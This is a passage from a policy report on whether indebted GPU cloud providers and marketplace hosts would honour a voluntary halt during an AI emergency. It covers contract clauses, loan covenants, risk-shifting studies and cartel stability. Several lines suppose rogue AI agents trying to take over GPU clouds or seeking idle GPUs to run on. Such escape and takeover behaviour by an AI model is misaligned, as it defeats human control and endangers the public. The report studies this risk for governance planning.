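Long leases add to the pressure. CoreWeave's large customer contracts run for four or five years, but its data-centre leases run for 12 to 15, according to an estimate cited by Cape Fear Advisors. In Haynes Boone's *Moerdler in Bisnow* (2026), Jeffrey Moerdler, a lawyer at the firm, says this mismatch makes some neoclouds resemble "WeWork 2.0". WeWork took long leases on offices, rented them out for short periods and went bankrupt in 2023.

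中财网's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026), a summary of brokers' research, puts depreciation at about half of neocloud revenue and interest at about a fifth. According to the same research, delivering capacity one quarter late is enough to push a project's return below the cost of its funding. A three-month halt early in a contract would probably have a similar effect. Some neoclouds would therefore enter a halt with strong sales and full order books but no money to spare.

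### When a contract lets a provider stop

CoreWeave is the best-documented case because it has filed several of its contracts with the US securities regulator, although it is far bigger than the providers this report covers. Two of its customers negotiated very different rules on when CoreWeave may cut off their service.

Under its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, CoreWeave may suspend service only in a few listed cases. It may suspend to obey a court injunction, subpoena or law-enforcement order, or a "legally binding demand from a regulatory agency" with authority over it. It may also suspend for a planned outage agreed by both sides, or because of force majeure, an event outside a party's control that prevents it from meeting its obligations. Other provisions cover payment and suspensions that OpenAI requests.

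Neither a request from Amazon or Microsoft nor a government appeal that stops short of an order fits any of the cases that involve legal authority. CoreWeave could try to argue force majeure, but it would have difficulty explaining why it could not deliver when it had chosen to stop and still had power and working machines. A voluntary stop without OpenAI's consent would therefore probably count as a breach. This conclusion is based on the wording of the contract, since no court has decided such a case.

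A binding order from the right regulator would protect CoreWeave from a claim of breach, but CoreWeave would still lose income. Under the agreement, OpenAI owes no fees for any service it does not receive during a permitted suspension, unless its own breach caused the order. CoreWeave must also keep the suspension as short as possible and use its best efforts to restart. A government that wanted providers to survive a long compulsory halt would have to deal with their debts as well as their contracts.

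A provider could lose a customer over a long halt even if the contract excuses the stop. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI can end an order after a force majeure delay of 30 days and recover any fees it has paid for services not yet performed. The clause might cover only late delivery, not a service that has started and then stopped. If it covers both, a two-month halt would allow OpenAI to end the order.

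CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is much looser, letting CoreWeave temporarily suspend service at its sole discretion, and without liability, for emergency maintenance or to protect its own or its suppliers' systems. If rogue AI agents were trying to take over GPU clouds, CoreWeave could plausibly rely on this clause. It would have a weaker case if the emergency concerned a model on somebody else's machines. The clause also covers government demands, but only ones that require CoreWeave to act. Meta pays for services it receives, so even a permitted suspension would cost CoreWeave revenue.

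A small provider's contracts may fall anywhere between these two. Its customers are often startups, which may have accepted its standard terms, which might include a broad right to suspend service. If it has one large customer, it probably had to accept that customer's terms. A provider that sells by the hour needs no right to suspend, but it loses its income as soon as it stops.

For a voluntary halt, the wording of the suspension clause in a provider's contracts could matter as much as its debts. If standard contracts let providers suspend service in response to a recognised AI emergency, those willing to stop could do so without being sued, though they would still lose the income.

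### When a halted customer still has to pay

Cape Fear Advisors reports that CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as committed under take-or-pay contracts. Under such contracts, OpenAI would still owe fees if it halted its own work while CoreWeave's machines remained available, but CoreWeave could not charge if it switched the machines off, because it would no longer be making them available.

The agreement with OpenAI gives CoreWeave an awkward incentive to keep its machines on during a halt. If both companies wanted to halt, they could cooperate by agreeing on a planned outage, but OpenAI would then stop paying. CoreWeave would do better to leave the machines on and let OpenAI leave them idle. A provider with a take-or-pay contract can therefore take part in a halt at little cost if its customer is the one that stops using the GPUs. But a rogue AI looking for somewhere to run would want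 idle GPUs with power and a network connection, so whether this arrangement is safe depends on what the emergency is.

Cape Fear Advisors describes a filed lease under which SpaceX rents GPUs from a company that the investment firm Apollo manages. SpaceX pays 5% of the financed cost each quarter, plus interest at a fixed rate, and reportedly has to pay even if the equipment fails. The owner could therefore probably switch the GPUs off without losing rent. CoreWeave's filed cloud agreements contain no promise by customers to pay if the equipment fails.

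Nvidia's guarantees might not help much either. Under its backstop programme, Nvidia promises, usually for six years, to rent a neocloud's GPUs at an agreed minimum price if no other customer will. Nishball and colleagues describe this as a take-or-pay commitment, so a provider that had switched its GPUs off could probably not claim the money. The programme does make it less tempting to profit from a shortage, because Nvidia takes a share of any rent above the minimum. In one of their examples, a customer pays $6.75 per GPU-hour, the minimum is $3.68 and Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, so the neocloud keeps $5.52. If the rent doubled to $13.50, it would keep about $9.57.

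Customer prepayments make stopping even riskier. CoreWeave's customers have paid 15–25% of a contract's value at signing, according to Data Gravity, and much of that cash goes straight into new equipment. A provider that broke its contract might have to return money it had already spent.

### How a broken contract reaches the lenders

In four of CoreWeave's newer loans, a material breach that gives the customer a right to terminate triggers a cash trap, even if the customer doesn't use that right. Money that would normally flow from the project to the parent company then stays with the lenders.

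In a halt, the parent company would lose new fees because the machines would be off, and it would lose access to any cash still in the project's account because the lenders would keep it there. The parent pays the interest on its own notes and the company's overheads, and it guarantees almost all the project loans. CoreWeave says it is complying with its loan terms, and it has not disclosed a cash trap.

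The provider's loan repayments would not fall with its income. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the repayment clauses of seven CoreWeave loans. The four newer loans follow a monthly schedule fixed at signing. Under one of the older loans, repayments stay at their planned level even if a customer later negotiates a cheaper or shorter contract, unless the lenders agree to a reduction.

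Two of the older loans can require faster repayment when a contract weakens. Under one of their tests, the cash expected from customer contracts must be at least 1.40 times the remaining loan payments. Suppose the contracts were due to bring in $140 million and the borrower still had to pay $100 million. If customers left and expected cash fell to $105 million, the borrower would have to repay enough early to reduce the remaining payments to $75 million.

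Even a short halt could affect the results of such tests. A filed loan amendment, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, a service that tracks public companies, compares three months of billings under OpenAI's contract with the cash the contract was supposed to produce. A one-month halt would remove about a third of the billings in that period.

The GPUs might keep running even if the provider defaulted. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion loan to xAI under which the lenders may take over its Colossus cluster and rent it out until they are repaid. They would have good reason to keep it running. Data Gravity cites estimates that a two- to three-year-old cluster is worth 50–70% of its original price as a working business, but perhaps only 30–50% if the owner must dismantle it and sell it quickly. McNulty doubts that lenders would find it easy to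 run a cluster, since data-centre GPUs fail at about 9% a year and the staff who know the cluster might leave. A small cluster could therefore shut down for lack of staff, or resume running under an owner who never agreed to the halt.

Small firms' loans may be stricter or looser than CoreWeave's. A simple equipment loan from a local bank might have no cash trap but require a personal guarantee from the founder. CoreWeave also has several projects and can sometimes cover a problem in one with money from elsewhere, which a provider with a single loan and one main customer can't do.

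### A provider with 1,000 GPUs

The following example shows how these costs add up. All the figures are assumptions, chosen to be reasonable for late 2026.

The provider owns 1,000 H100s and sells each one for 584 hours a month, or 80% of the time. It charges $2.74 an hour, the mid-October price of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds. Its avoidable cost, mostly electricity, is $0.30 for each hour sold. Rent, staff and other fixed costs come to $350 per GPU per month. It borrowed $20,000 per GPU, to be repaid over 36 months at 14% interest, a somewhat higher rate than small neoclouds were quoted before the squeeze. The monthly loan payment is $684 per GPU. The provider sells by the hour, so it would not breach any contract by stopping.

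Each GPU brings in about $1,600 a month. Subtracting $175 for avoidable costs leaves $1,425, and then subtracting the fixed costs and the loan payment leaves $391. The company therefore nets $0.39 million a month while it runs. Lenders would consider it fairly healthy, because its cash before loan payments is 1.57 times those payments.

If the provider stops, it still owes $350 and $684 per GPU, so it loses $1.03 million a month. With $1.5 million in the bank, it runs out of money in about six weeks.

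| Rental price per GPU-hour | Monthly result if running | Monthly result if stopped | Advantage of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.37 (half) | −$0.41 million | −$1.03 million | $0.62 million |
| $2.74 (unchanged) | +$0.39 million | −$1.03 million | $1.42 million |
| $5.48 (double) | +$1.99 million | −$1.03 million | $3.03 million |

The provider does better by running than by stopping in every row. A price rise strengthens the incentive to defy the halt, but the provider would have one even if prices fell by half, because it would lose less money each month by running than by stopping. On these assumptions, running stays the better choice until the price falls to $0.30 an hour, where rental income only just covers the costs the provider could avoid by stopping. If the provider kept the old price but lost half its customers, it would still be $0.71 million a month better off running than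 stopping.

The loan doesn't change the last column, because the provider owes the $684 whether it runs or not. A competitor with identical machines and no debt gains exactly as much by running. Debt does affect how long a provider can stay stopped. The debt-free competitor would lose $0.35 million a month while stopped, so $1.5 million would last it more than four months. The indebted provider could last as long if its lenders suspended its payments. If they let it pay only the interest, which starts at $233 per GPU per month, it could last about eleven weeks. Lenders could therefore help a provider stay stopped for longer, but it would still have the incentive to break the halt.

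The result changes more if the provider has a take-or-pay contract. Suppose one customer rents all the machines for the same monthly income and then decides to halt. The provider keeps the GPUs available, still receives its $1.6 million and saves some electricity. It could net up to $0.57 million a month, more than before the halt.

If the provider itself stopped, it would do worse than the table suggests. Suppose the customer had signed a one-year contract for $19.2 million and paid 20% in advance. Halfway through the year, the provider would still not have earned $1.92 million of that payment. If the customer could cancel and reclaim that amount, the refund alone would exceed the provider's cash.

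Real providers will differ from this one, above all in how much cash they hold. The avoidable cost of $0.30 an hour is probably high, because it would pay for fairly expensive electricity, and some providers must pay for a fixed amount of power whether or not they use it. A lower figure would make running more attractive. The example also omits the reputational harm of defying an emergency request and any liability for what the provider's machines do. Together, these would have to cost this firm more than $1.4 million a month for stopping to make financial sense.

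### Marketplace hosts

A marketplace host earns less but may also risk less. Customers use platforms such as Vast.ai for their flexibility. *Amid an A.I. Chip Shortage, the GPU Rental Market Is Booming* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot developer who rents 100 GPUs for training and then thousands if the product succeeds. Such customers can also leave quickly, so a host usually has no guaranteed income to show a lender.

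In another hypothetical example, a host rents out eight gaming GPUs, each for 438 hours a month (60% of the time) at $0.40 an hour. The platform keeps a quarter of the rent. Each card uses half a kilowatt, and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Customers pay $1,402 a month, of which the host receives $1,051, spends $263 on electricity and keeps about $790. If rents doubled, the host would keep about $1,840.

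Whether a host can afford to lose the rental income depends on how it paid for its GPUs. A hobbyist who bought them with savings loses a side income but has no loan to default on. One who borrowed the whole price, say $16,000 over three years at 20%, would owe about $595 a month. A borrower with a salary could keep up those payments during a halt, but one living on the rental income could not. Most hosts have no long contract to pledge, so any loan probably rests on their personal credit, and a default could cost them more than the GPUs.

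Hosts have more alternatives to AI work than neoclouds do. During a halt, they could use their gaming cards for games, video rendering or other graphics work, or sell them to gamers. They could also mine cryptocurrency, but this has been much less profitable since 2022, when Ethereum, then the main currency people mined with GPUs, stopped using miners. If rendering work brought our host $300 a month after electricity, joining the halt would cost $490 a month instead of $790. An H100 can run scientific simulations, but it has fewer alternative uses than a gaming card because Nvidia designed it for data centres and gave it little graphics capability.

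The platform controls the listings and the payments, so if it joined the halt it could stop taking AI jobs on all its hosts' machines at once. It could also remove a host that ignored the request. Since there are far fewer platforms than hosts, far fewer parties would have to decide whether to stop. A host could still move to another marketplace or deal with customers directly, though it would lose time and perhaps the reviews or rankings that had brought it customers.

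A platform has its own reason to stay open: in the example, it earns about $350 a month from one host without owning any of the GPUs, and that fee would double if rents did. But closing would be less risky for a platform than for a host that has borrowed, because the platform has no GPU loans to repay. Persuading a few platforms to stop could therefore be cheaper than persuading thousands of hosts, but hosts on the platforms that closed could move to any that refused.

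## Do firms close to default break rules more often?

In the 1,000-GPU example, the loan shortened the time a provider could stay closed but did not change what it gained by running. The example left out the risk that running might go badly wrong. With that risk, debt can affect the decision more directly, because lenders bear part of any loss.

### Why an owner near default might gamble

The owners of a limited company can lose no more than they put into it. Jensen and Meckling (1976) imagined an entrepreneur with $10,000 of personal money in a firm that had borrowed $100 million. The entrepreneur would have a strong incentive to choose ventures with a huge payoff but little chance of success, since he would keep most of the gains and the creditors would bear most of the losses. Economists call this behaviour risk-shifting.

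The same paper treats a share in an indebted firm as an option. The shareholders can buy the firm back from its lenders by repaying the debt, or leave it to them if it is worth less than it owes. A more uncertain future makes this option more valuable, because the shareholders benefit if the firm does well but don't have to cover the lenders' losses if it does badly.

Lenders know this, so nobody would lend $100 million on those terms. A neocloud usually starts far from that extreme, but if its chips lose value faster than it repays the loan, the owner's share can disappear.

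Suppose a provider owes $20 million. If it joins a long halt, it will be worth $18 million at the end. The lenders will take all of that, and the shares will be worthless. If it keeps running, it has a 60% chance of avoiding harm and being worth $24 million. Otherwise a rogue AI takes over its machines, its value drops to $6 million, and people outside the company lose $50 million. All these numbers are invented, and the 40% chance of disaster is deliberately high.

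| | Owner | Lenders | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | $0 | $18 million | $0 |
| Run, unharmed (60%) | $4 million | $20 million | $0 |
| Run, machines taken over (40%) | $0 | $6 million | −$50 million |
| Run, average | $2.4 million | $14.4 million | −$20 million |

Running during the halt lowers the company's average value from $18 million to $16.8 million, so it leaves the owner and lenders worse off as a group. The owner would still choose to run, even with a 1% chance of success, because halting leaves the owner with nothing.

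With a debt of only $5 million, the same owner would have $13 million after a halt and an average of $11.8 million after running. That owner would halt unless the chance of coming through was above two-thirds. The same threshold applies to an owner who had personally guaranteed the $20 million loan and could afford to pay, because halting would cost $2 million and running would cost an average of $3.2 million.

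### Evidence that money trouble worsens conduct

The most direct evidence concerns water pollution. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed roughly 350 US firms that had permits to discharge pollutants and later filed for bankruptcy. He matched each of their facilities to five similar ones whose owners did not go bankrupt. As bankruptcy approached, the firms became about 50% more likely to exceed their permitted limits than they had been four or more years earlier. Discharges of at least twice the limit became about 75% more common in the last two years. Compliance worsened most at the firms with the least capital and the least cash.

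After filing, these firms quickly returned to their earlier level of compliance, and those that reorganised stayed at that level after leaving bankruptcy. Bad management could cause both pollution and bankruptcy, but it would not easily explain such a fast recovery.

Workplace safety follows a similar pattern. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used 43,721 annual injury records from workplaces at 2,251 US firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation higher (about 22 percentage points), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, relative to the average rate. For injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day, the increase was 6.5%.

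Cohn and Wardlaw warn that this comparison alone is not strong evidence that debt causes injuries. They therefore examined three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, the credit crisis of 2007–08 and large swings in the oil price. On average, an increase in cash flow of one standard deviation reduced injuries by about 8% to 12%. The oil test covered only 19 affected firms, but the results of all three tests were broadly consistent.

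Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied the toxic releases of listed US firms from 1990 to 2014. They too looked for events that gave some firms more money than others. These were the same tax break, rises in the value of firms' real estate that let them borrow more, and rises in share prices when money flowed into mutual funds. Easing a firm's finances reduced its releases by 8% to 18%, averaging about 14%. They also found that small polluters, which regulators watch less closely, responded much more to financial pressure than large ones.

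All these events changed how much money a firm had. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) comes closer to testing Jensen and Meckling's theory because it studies a change in who bears the loss. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold some parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Akey and Appel found that the subsidiaries of the newly protected parents then released 5% to 9% more toxic chemicals. These subsidiaries invested less in pollution control but did not produce more. The increase in pollution came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries.

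More recently, Barbaglia, Taglialatela and colleagues (2025) found in *The environmental cost of financial distress* that firms in crisis were also more likely to drop environmentally friendly practices and that their carbon intensity rose.

### Evidence that distressed firms avoid risk

*Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) tested the theory on 184 oil and gas companies. The industry suits the test because firms separately report their spending on exploring for new fields and developing known ones. About 26% of the exploratory wells in the sample failed, compared with 4% of the development wells. If owners near default prefer riskier projects, exploration's share of spending should rise with debt.

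Gilje found the opposite. When a firm's debt was one standard deviation higher, exploration's share of its investment fell by 8.5% relative to the average share. When its debt was in the top quarter of the sample, the share fell by 21.6%. Firms also became more cautious in the years before bankruptcy. The market shocks of 1998 and 2008, which suddenly increased some firms' debt burden, had the same effect.

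In *How Costly Is Financial (Not Economic) Distress?*, Andrade and Kaplan (1998) found little risk-taking in 31 heavily indebted transactions that ended in distress.

The evidence on safety is also mixed. Ohlrogge cites a 1989 study by Feinstein that found no increase in safety violations at nuclear power plants as their owners' credit ratings fell. However, US law requires those plants to carry a lot of insurance, and the premiums depend on risk, so a careless owner immediately pays more. Filer and Golbe (2003) found that firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace-safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that a firm can become more dangerous without committing a violation that an inspector would notice.

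In theory, being close to default could also make a firm more careful. In a 1990 paper that Ohlrogge discusses, Beard pointed out that when a firm is nearly insolvent, the money it spends on preventing harm comes largely out of what its creditors would recover. The owners therefore pay little for a precaution that protects whatever stake they have left. This argument only works if the owners would still have a stake after complying, so it could apply to a cheap safety measure but not to a halt that would wipe out their stake.

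### How a firm can cut risk and safety together

Exploratory wells and maintenance both cost money now for a benefit that may come later, so a firm short of cash has reason to drill fewer wells and skip more maintenance. The two groups of studies therefore conflict less than they seem to.

Research on the oil and gas industry supports this reading. In *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, Bellon and Boualam (2024) found that firms pollute more intensively as they become more distressed, although Gilje found less exploration in the same industry. In *Drilling and Debt*, Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2020) studied individual projects at 69 firms. Heavily indebted firms completed projects early even though this reduced the projects' long-run returns, apparently because finished projects made better collateral. They did this especially just before they renegotiated their debts.

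Running GPUs through a halt is more like skipping maintenance than drilling an exploratory well, because the financial benefit is immediate and any harm comes later, mostly to other people. The studies of injuries and pollution are therefore a better guide to how providers would behave during a halt than the studies of investment.

Lenders' role fits the same explanation. Gilje found that firms cut risk most when they had bank loans, debts due soon and strict covenants (the financial conditions attached to a loan). Banks have more reason to discourage gambles with their own money than to care about harm to anyone else.

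Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, studied 2,049 US firms from 2000 to 2017. Even a small breach of a debt covenant lets a lender demand early repayment or new terms, so the researchers could compare firms that had barely breached with firms that had barely complied. In the year after a breach, accidents rose by 22% and safety penalties by 83%. The increase in accidents appeared only in firms with no credit rating or very high debt, and it was weaker where many workers belonged to a union. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that firms cut staff and safety spending to satisfy their lenders.

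A lender's support for a halt would therefore depend on whether it thought its own collateral was in danger. In the table above, the lenders do better if the provider halts, but if the chance of coming through unharmed were above about 86%, they would do better if it kept running. Many lenders would probably put the chance higher, because a rogue AI would have hundreds of providers to choose from. The owner and the lenders would then agree to keep the machines on, and the public would bear the remaining risk.

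### When the rule is only a request

The water polluters that Ohlrogge studied broke binding rules and risked fines, orders to install new equipment and, in serious cases, prosecution. A provider that ignores a voluntary request risks none of these for the refusal itself. It also has nothing to hide from an inspector and need not spend any money, because it only has to carry on. In these respects, defying a halt is easier than exceeding a discharge permit. The studies by Xu and Kim and by Akey and Appel are a closer match, because they measured firms' toxic releases, whether or not they broke a rule. Xu and Kim found that financial pressure affected pollution more where enforcement was weak, and a voluntary halt has no enforcement.

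Complying with a halt is also far more expensive than complying with wastewater rules. Ohlrogge cites a survey of 97 chemical plants in which the median plant assigned 3% of its employees to managing wastewater. A halted provider gives up nearly all its income. A company willing to bear the expense of managing its wastewater might still refuse to close for two months.

For this reason, the percentages should not be applied to GPU providers. A 50% rise in violations does not mean that half of all distressed firms break the rules, and it cannot be used to estimate how many providers would refuse a halt. Many healthy companies might refuse too, since they also gain by running. The studies do support the prediction that, of two providers that receive the same request, the one with less cash is more likely to keep running or to be the first to restart.

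A provider already in bankruptcy might be an exception. US bankruptcy law pauses the collection of old debts, and Ohlrogge thinks this partly explains why compliance recovers after filing. The same pause would help a provider stay closed longer, although its creditors might still press it to earn what it could.

### Reputation with customers, buyers and Nvidia

A provider that expects to survive has a reputation to protect. Gilje suggests that firms avoid risk partly because they will want to borrow again. In interviews by Gunningham and colleagues (2005), which Ohlrogge summarises, managers of chemical and electroplating plants worried that a record of violations would lead their neighbours to oppose future permits. Some also said that their business customers pressed them to avoid violations.

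Small GPU providers have similar relationships. Microsoft, one of their customers, would also be one of the companies asking for the halt, and it might not give another contract to a provider that refused. A provider that hoped to sell itself to a large cloud company would have even more to lose. Nvidia's response is harder to predict. It could withhold new chips or rent guarantees from providers that defied the halt, but they are also its customers, and it might not want to punish them unless it had publicly supported the halt.

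In the 1,000-GPU example, running for two months at unchanged rents leaves the provider about $2.8 million better off than stopping, so the harm to its reputation would have to cost more than that to deter it. Suppose its owners hope to sell the company for a gain of $10 million, and defying the halt would lower the chance of a sale by 30 percentage points. Defiance would then cost them $3 million on average, slightly more than the provider gains by running. If rents doubled, running would be worth $6.1 million, and the hope of a sale would no longer be enough to deter them.

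The calculation also assumes that the provider survives the halt. This provider would run out of money after about six weeks, and its owners would then have no company to sell. Ohlrogge describes owners in this position as in a "last period". They believe their stake will disappear unless they put the firm's immediate needs first, so future penalties and damage to its reputation hardly deter them. Reputation would therefore restrain a provider that has savings or expects a rescue much more than one that has neither.

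It is also unclear how severely markets punish bad conduct. Karpoff and colleagues (2005) found that when the press reported that a listed company had broken environmental law, its market value fell by about as much as the penalties it later paid. This suggests that damage to the company's reputation explained little of the fall. Ohlrogge objects that penalties often come long after the news, so the study may have missed part of the loss.

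Some lenders might prefer a provider that had stayed open during the halt. Its machines would be full and its recent income high, which would help it renegotiate a loan at that time. Oil firms responded to a similar incentive when they rushed to finish projects before talks with their creditors. A marketplace host would risk less damage to its reputation than a neocloud, since few of its customers know who it is.

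### Fear of the danger itself

An AI emergency could harm the managers who keep their GPUs running, along with their families and staff, whereas a factory manager who lets waste into a river mostly harms other people. Many GPU managers might switch off for that reason alone, especially if rogue AI agents were trying to take over small GPU clouds, as Sutskever warned, because their own machines would then be at risk.

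If the danger came from elsewhere, fear would be a weaker reason to stop. A thousand GPUs are a tiny part of the world's supply, and turning them off would barely change anyone's safety if other providers stayed on, so each manager could be frightened and still see no point in closing. Some would also doubt the warning because it came from their largest competitors. But those competitors would be giving up far more income than they were asking of any small provider, which should make the warning more believable.

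Conscience could also matter. About half of the managers whom Gunningham and colleagues interviewed felt a moral obligation to comply with regulations, and many others followed the rules without working out whether it paid. A request from other companies lacks the authority of law. It might carry moral weight in a visible emergency, but the pollution studies can't show how much.

Whether managers act on such feelings may depend on their own career prospects. Kang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Managerial Career Concerns and Corporate Environmental Policies*, examined US states whose courts had adopted a doctrine that reduces chief executives' chances of finding a job elsewhere. Toxic emissions from firms based in those states rose afterwards, particularly where the chief executive was at high risk of dismissal. Firms whose emissions rose more also tended to improve their financial results more.

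A founder who would lose both a company and a livelihood in a halt is under similar pressure. An executive whom other AI companies would hire has less to lose if the firm closes. As long as people who can run GPU clusters are in strong demand, more managers may be in that position than in an ordinary industry.

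## Do voluntary withdrawals hold when outsiders profit from them?

Every provider that joins a halt makes GPU time scarcer, which makes it more profitable for the others to keep selling. Economists have long studied this problem in cartels and environmental treaties. Several industries have also suddenly lost large suppliers or buyers, and their records show how quickly others replaced them.

### Why outsiders do better than members

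A standard model comes from d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues' *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983). In an industry of identical firms, some form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price. The outsiders accept that price and sell as much as they profitably can. They always earn more than the members, because they sell more at the same price. In 1950, the economist George Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers, writing that firms gave a merger's promoter "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

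A cartel is stable if it meets two conditions:

- Internal stability: no member would earn more by leaving.
- External stability: no outsider would earn more by joining.

M(k) is a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and O(k) is an outsider's. Internal stability requires O(k − 1) ≤ M(k), and external stability requires M(k + 1) ≤ O(k). A firm that leaves a cartel of k members gets O(k − 1), not the higher O(k), because its extra output lowers the price.

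In the paper's example, n firms face a total demand of n(1 − p) at price p, and each pays q²/2 to produce q units. Applying this to ten firms gives the profits below, compared with profits without a cartel.

| Members of the cartel | Member's gain | Outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| 7 | 14.0% | 29.9% |
| 9 | 25.4% | 57.2% |
| 10 | 33.3% | – |

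If all ten firms join, each gains 33%, but any one could gain 57% instead by leaving. Leaving remains more profitable until only three members are left. In a cartel of four, each member gains 4.2% but could gain 4.7% by leaving. In a cartel of three, each gains 2.3% and would gain only 2.0% by leaving, so it stays.

The last column rises because a larger cartel withholds more output and pushes the price up further, though this need not happen in every market. In the example, three is the only stable cartel size whenever there are at least four firms. A stable cartel in an industry of 200 such firms would contain 1.5% of them.

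Models of environmental treaties fit a total halt better than models of cartels do. Cartel members still sell at the higher price, but a provider that joins a total halt sells nothing, so it does not benefit from that price. It gains a lower risk of disaster, which outsiders enjoy too. Similarly, every country benefits from cleaner air, but each pays for its own share of the clean-up.

A study by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes a model of treaty membership by the economist Scott Barrett, with ten identical countries. Without a treaty, each country's net benefit is 3,800 units. If all ten sign, each gets 20,000, but a country that left would get 32,600. Only a treaty with three members is stable. Each member then gets 4,600 and each outsider 6,200, for a total of 57,200, compared with 200,000 if all ten sign and stay.

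Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) finds that treaties to cut pollution can achieve little when many countries share the resource. In its model, the only punishment for a country that leaves is that the remaining members cut pollution less. In a large group, one exit barely changes what the others do, so this punishment is too weak to deter anyone.

The same model produces treaties with no members or with everyone under other assumptions about costs and benefits, so the number three is not a forecast for GPU providers. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) concludes that, depending on the problem, cooperation can fail among three countries or succeed among 200. According to Posada's later work on cartel theory, outsiders may not gain when products differ. Similarly, a provider that can't run closed models might not gain from a halt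 if most displaced customers wanted one.

Agreements can also weaken over time. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI pause between two rival states. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a state that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the more monitoring is needed to deter it. In Gan's illustrative example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The model is about governments, and a halt lasting weeks would end long before either point.

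### Why a large member may stay where a small one leaves

Suppose outsiders hold 30% of the world's rentable capacity and a large cloud with 20% restarts. If demand for the available machines stayed the same and the two elasticities in the earlier price formula summed to 1, the price would fall by 40%. If a provider with 0.01% of capacity restarted instead, the price would fall by about 0.03%. The small provider could therefore expect to earn nearly the full shortage price, whereas the large cloud would sharply lower that price by returning.

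Lower prices alone would not stop a large cloud provider from restarting, since some income is better than none. It has a stronger reason to stay closed, which is that the halt would probably collapse if it restarted. If Amazon reopened, Microsoft and Google would see little point in staying closed while it took their customers. A large provider's decision therefore probably determines whether the halt survives. A company with 1,000 GPUs would barely change the danger by restarting, so it has only its own income to consider.

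Evidence from the chemical industry supports part of this reasoning. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the main US chemical trade association started in 1989. Public opinion had turned against the industry after several accidents, especially the one at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Larger firms, better-known firms and firms that concentrated on chemicals had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, and they were the most likely to take part.

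Joining did not make members cut their toxic releases any faster. The study followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996 and compared each one's releases with those of similar-sized facilities in the same line of business. In the simpler analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. The safer conclusion is that membership made no measurable difference. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

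The programme let members set their own targets and assess themselves, and it required no outside inspection. By the time of the study, the association had not expelled anyone for poor performance. The programme also attracted dirtier firms, perhaps because membership gave them some cover. King and Lenox contrast it with a nuclear industry body that worked better and was backed by a government regulator. In a later Tuck School of Business summary, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King adds that successful programmes often use outside inspectors and rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

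A total halt would be harder to join in name only than a narrower one, because any running machine would break it and a data centre's power use would give a strong clue that machines were running. Under a narrower halt, a neocloud could promise to run no large training jobs and then not check what its customers were doing.

### Bans on bitcoin mining and AI chip exports

A ban legally requires firms to stop, so the outsiders are those whom the law does not reach or who break it. Bans are therefore better evidence of how others respond when a large share of supply disappears than of whether firms would stop when asked.

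In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining. Miners use specialised computers that compete to process transactions and earn new bitcoins. Provinces closed mines within weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which maps the industry, estimated that China's share of world mining power fell from 44% in May to zero in July.

The miners who remained benefited automatically. Bitcoin releases new coins at a nearly constant rate however many machines compete for them, and the network makes its calculations easier when machines drop out. The difficulty of these calculations fell by 45% between mid-May and mid-July, so each remaining machine earned about 80% more coins. The earlier price formula gives the same result if m and e+s are both 1. The gain in dollars was much smaller because bitcoin's price fell by more than a third in those two months.

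Bitcoin's mining difficulty passed its May 2021 level in January 2022, about eight months after China's crackdown began. Some of the new capacity came from machines miners abroad had already ordered, and some from machines Chinese owners shipped out of the country. Between April and August 2021, the US share of mining rose from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%, although these were shares of a smaller total. Kazakhstan then ran short of electricity and cut miners off.

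Mining also continued in China. The Cambridge Centre's estimate of the country's share of world mining jumped from zero in August 2021 to 22% in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt that much in a month, so many of them had probably never stopped. In November 2025 Reuters reported an estimate of about 14%. A large amount of mining had therefore continued in secret when it appeared to have stopped completely, even though the authorities could punish anyone they caught.

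Some firms suffered long after the closures. The mining company Poolin filed for bankruptcy with more than $173 million in liabilities and blamed the Chinese ban and price swings, according to Law360's *Crypto Miner Poolin Hits Ch. 11 After China Ban, Market Slump*. A GPU provider that obeyed a long halt could likewise still have financial problems years later.

Mining capacity can also return quickly when its owners want it to. The network's computing power fell below 850 exahashes (billion billion calculations) per second in August 2026 and recovered to 1,010 by October, a rise of at least 19% in about two months, according to the Russian news site SIA's *Майнинг биткоина восстановился после «медвежьего рынка хешрейта»* (2026). The cause is unclear, but that much new equipment would be hard to build in the time, so much of the increase probably came from existing machines being switched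 back on.

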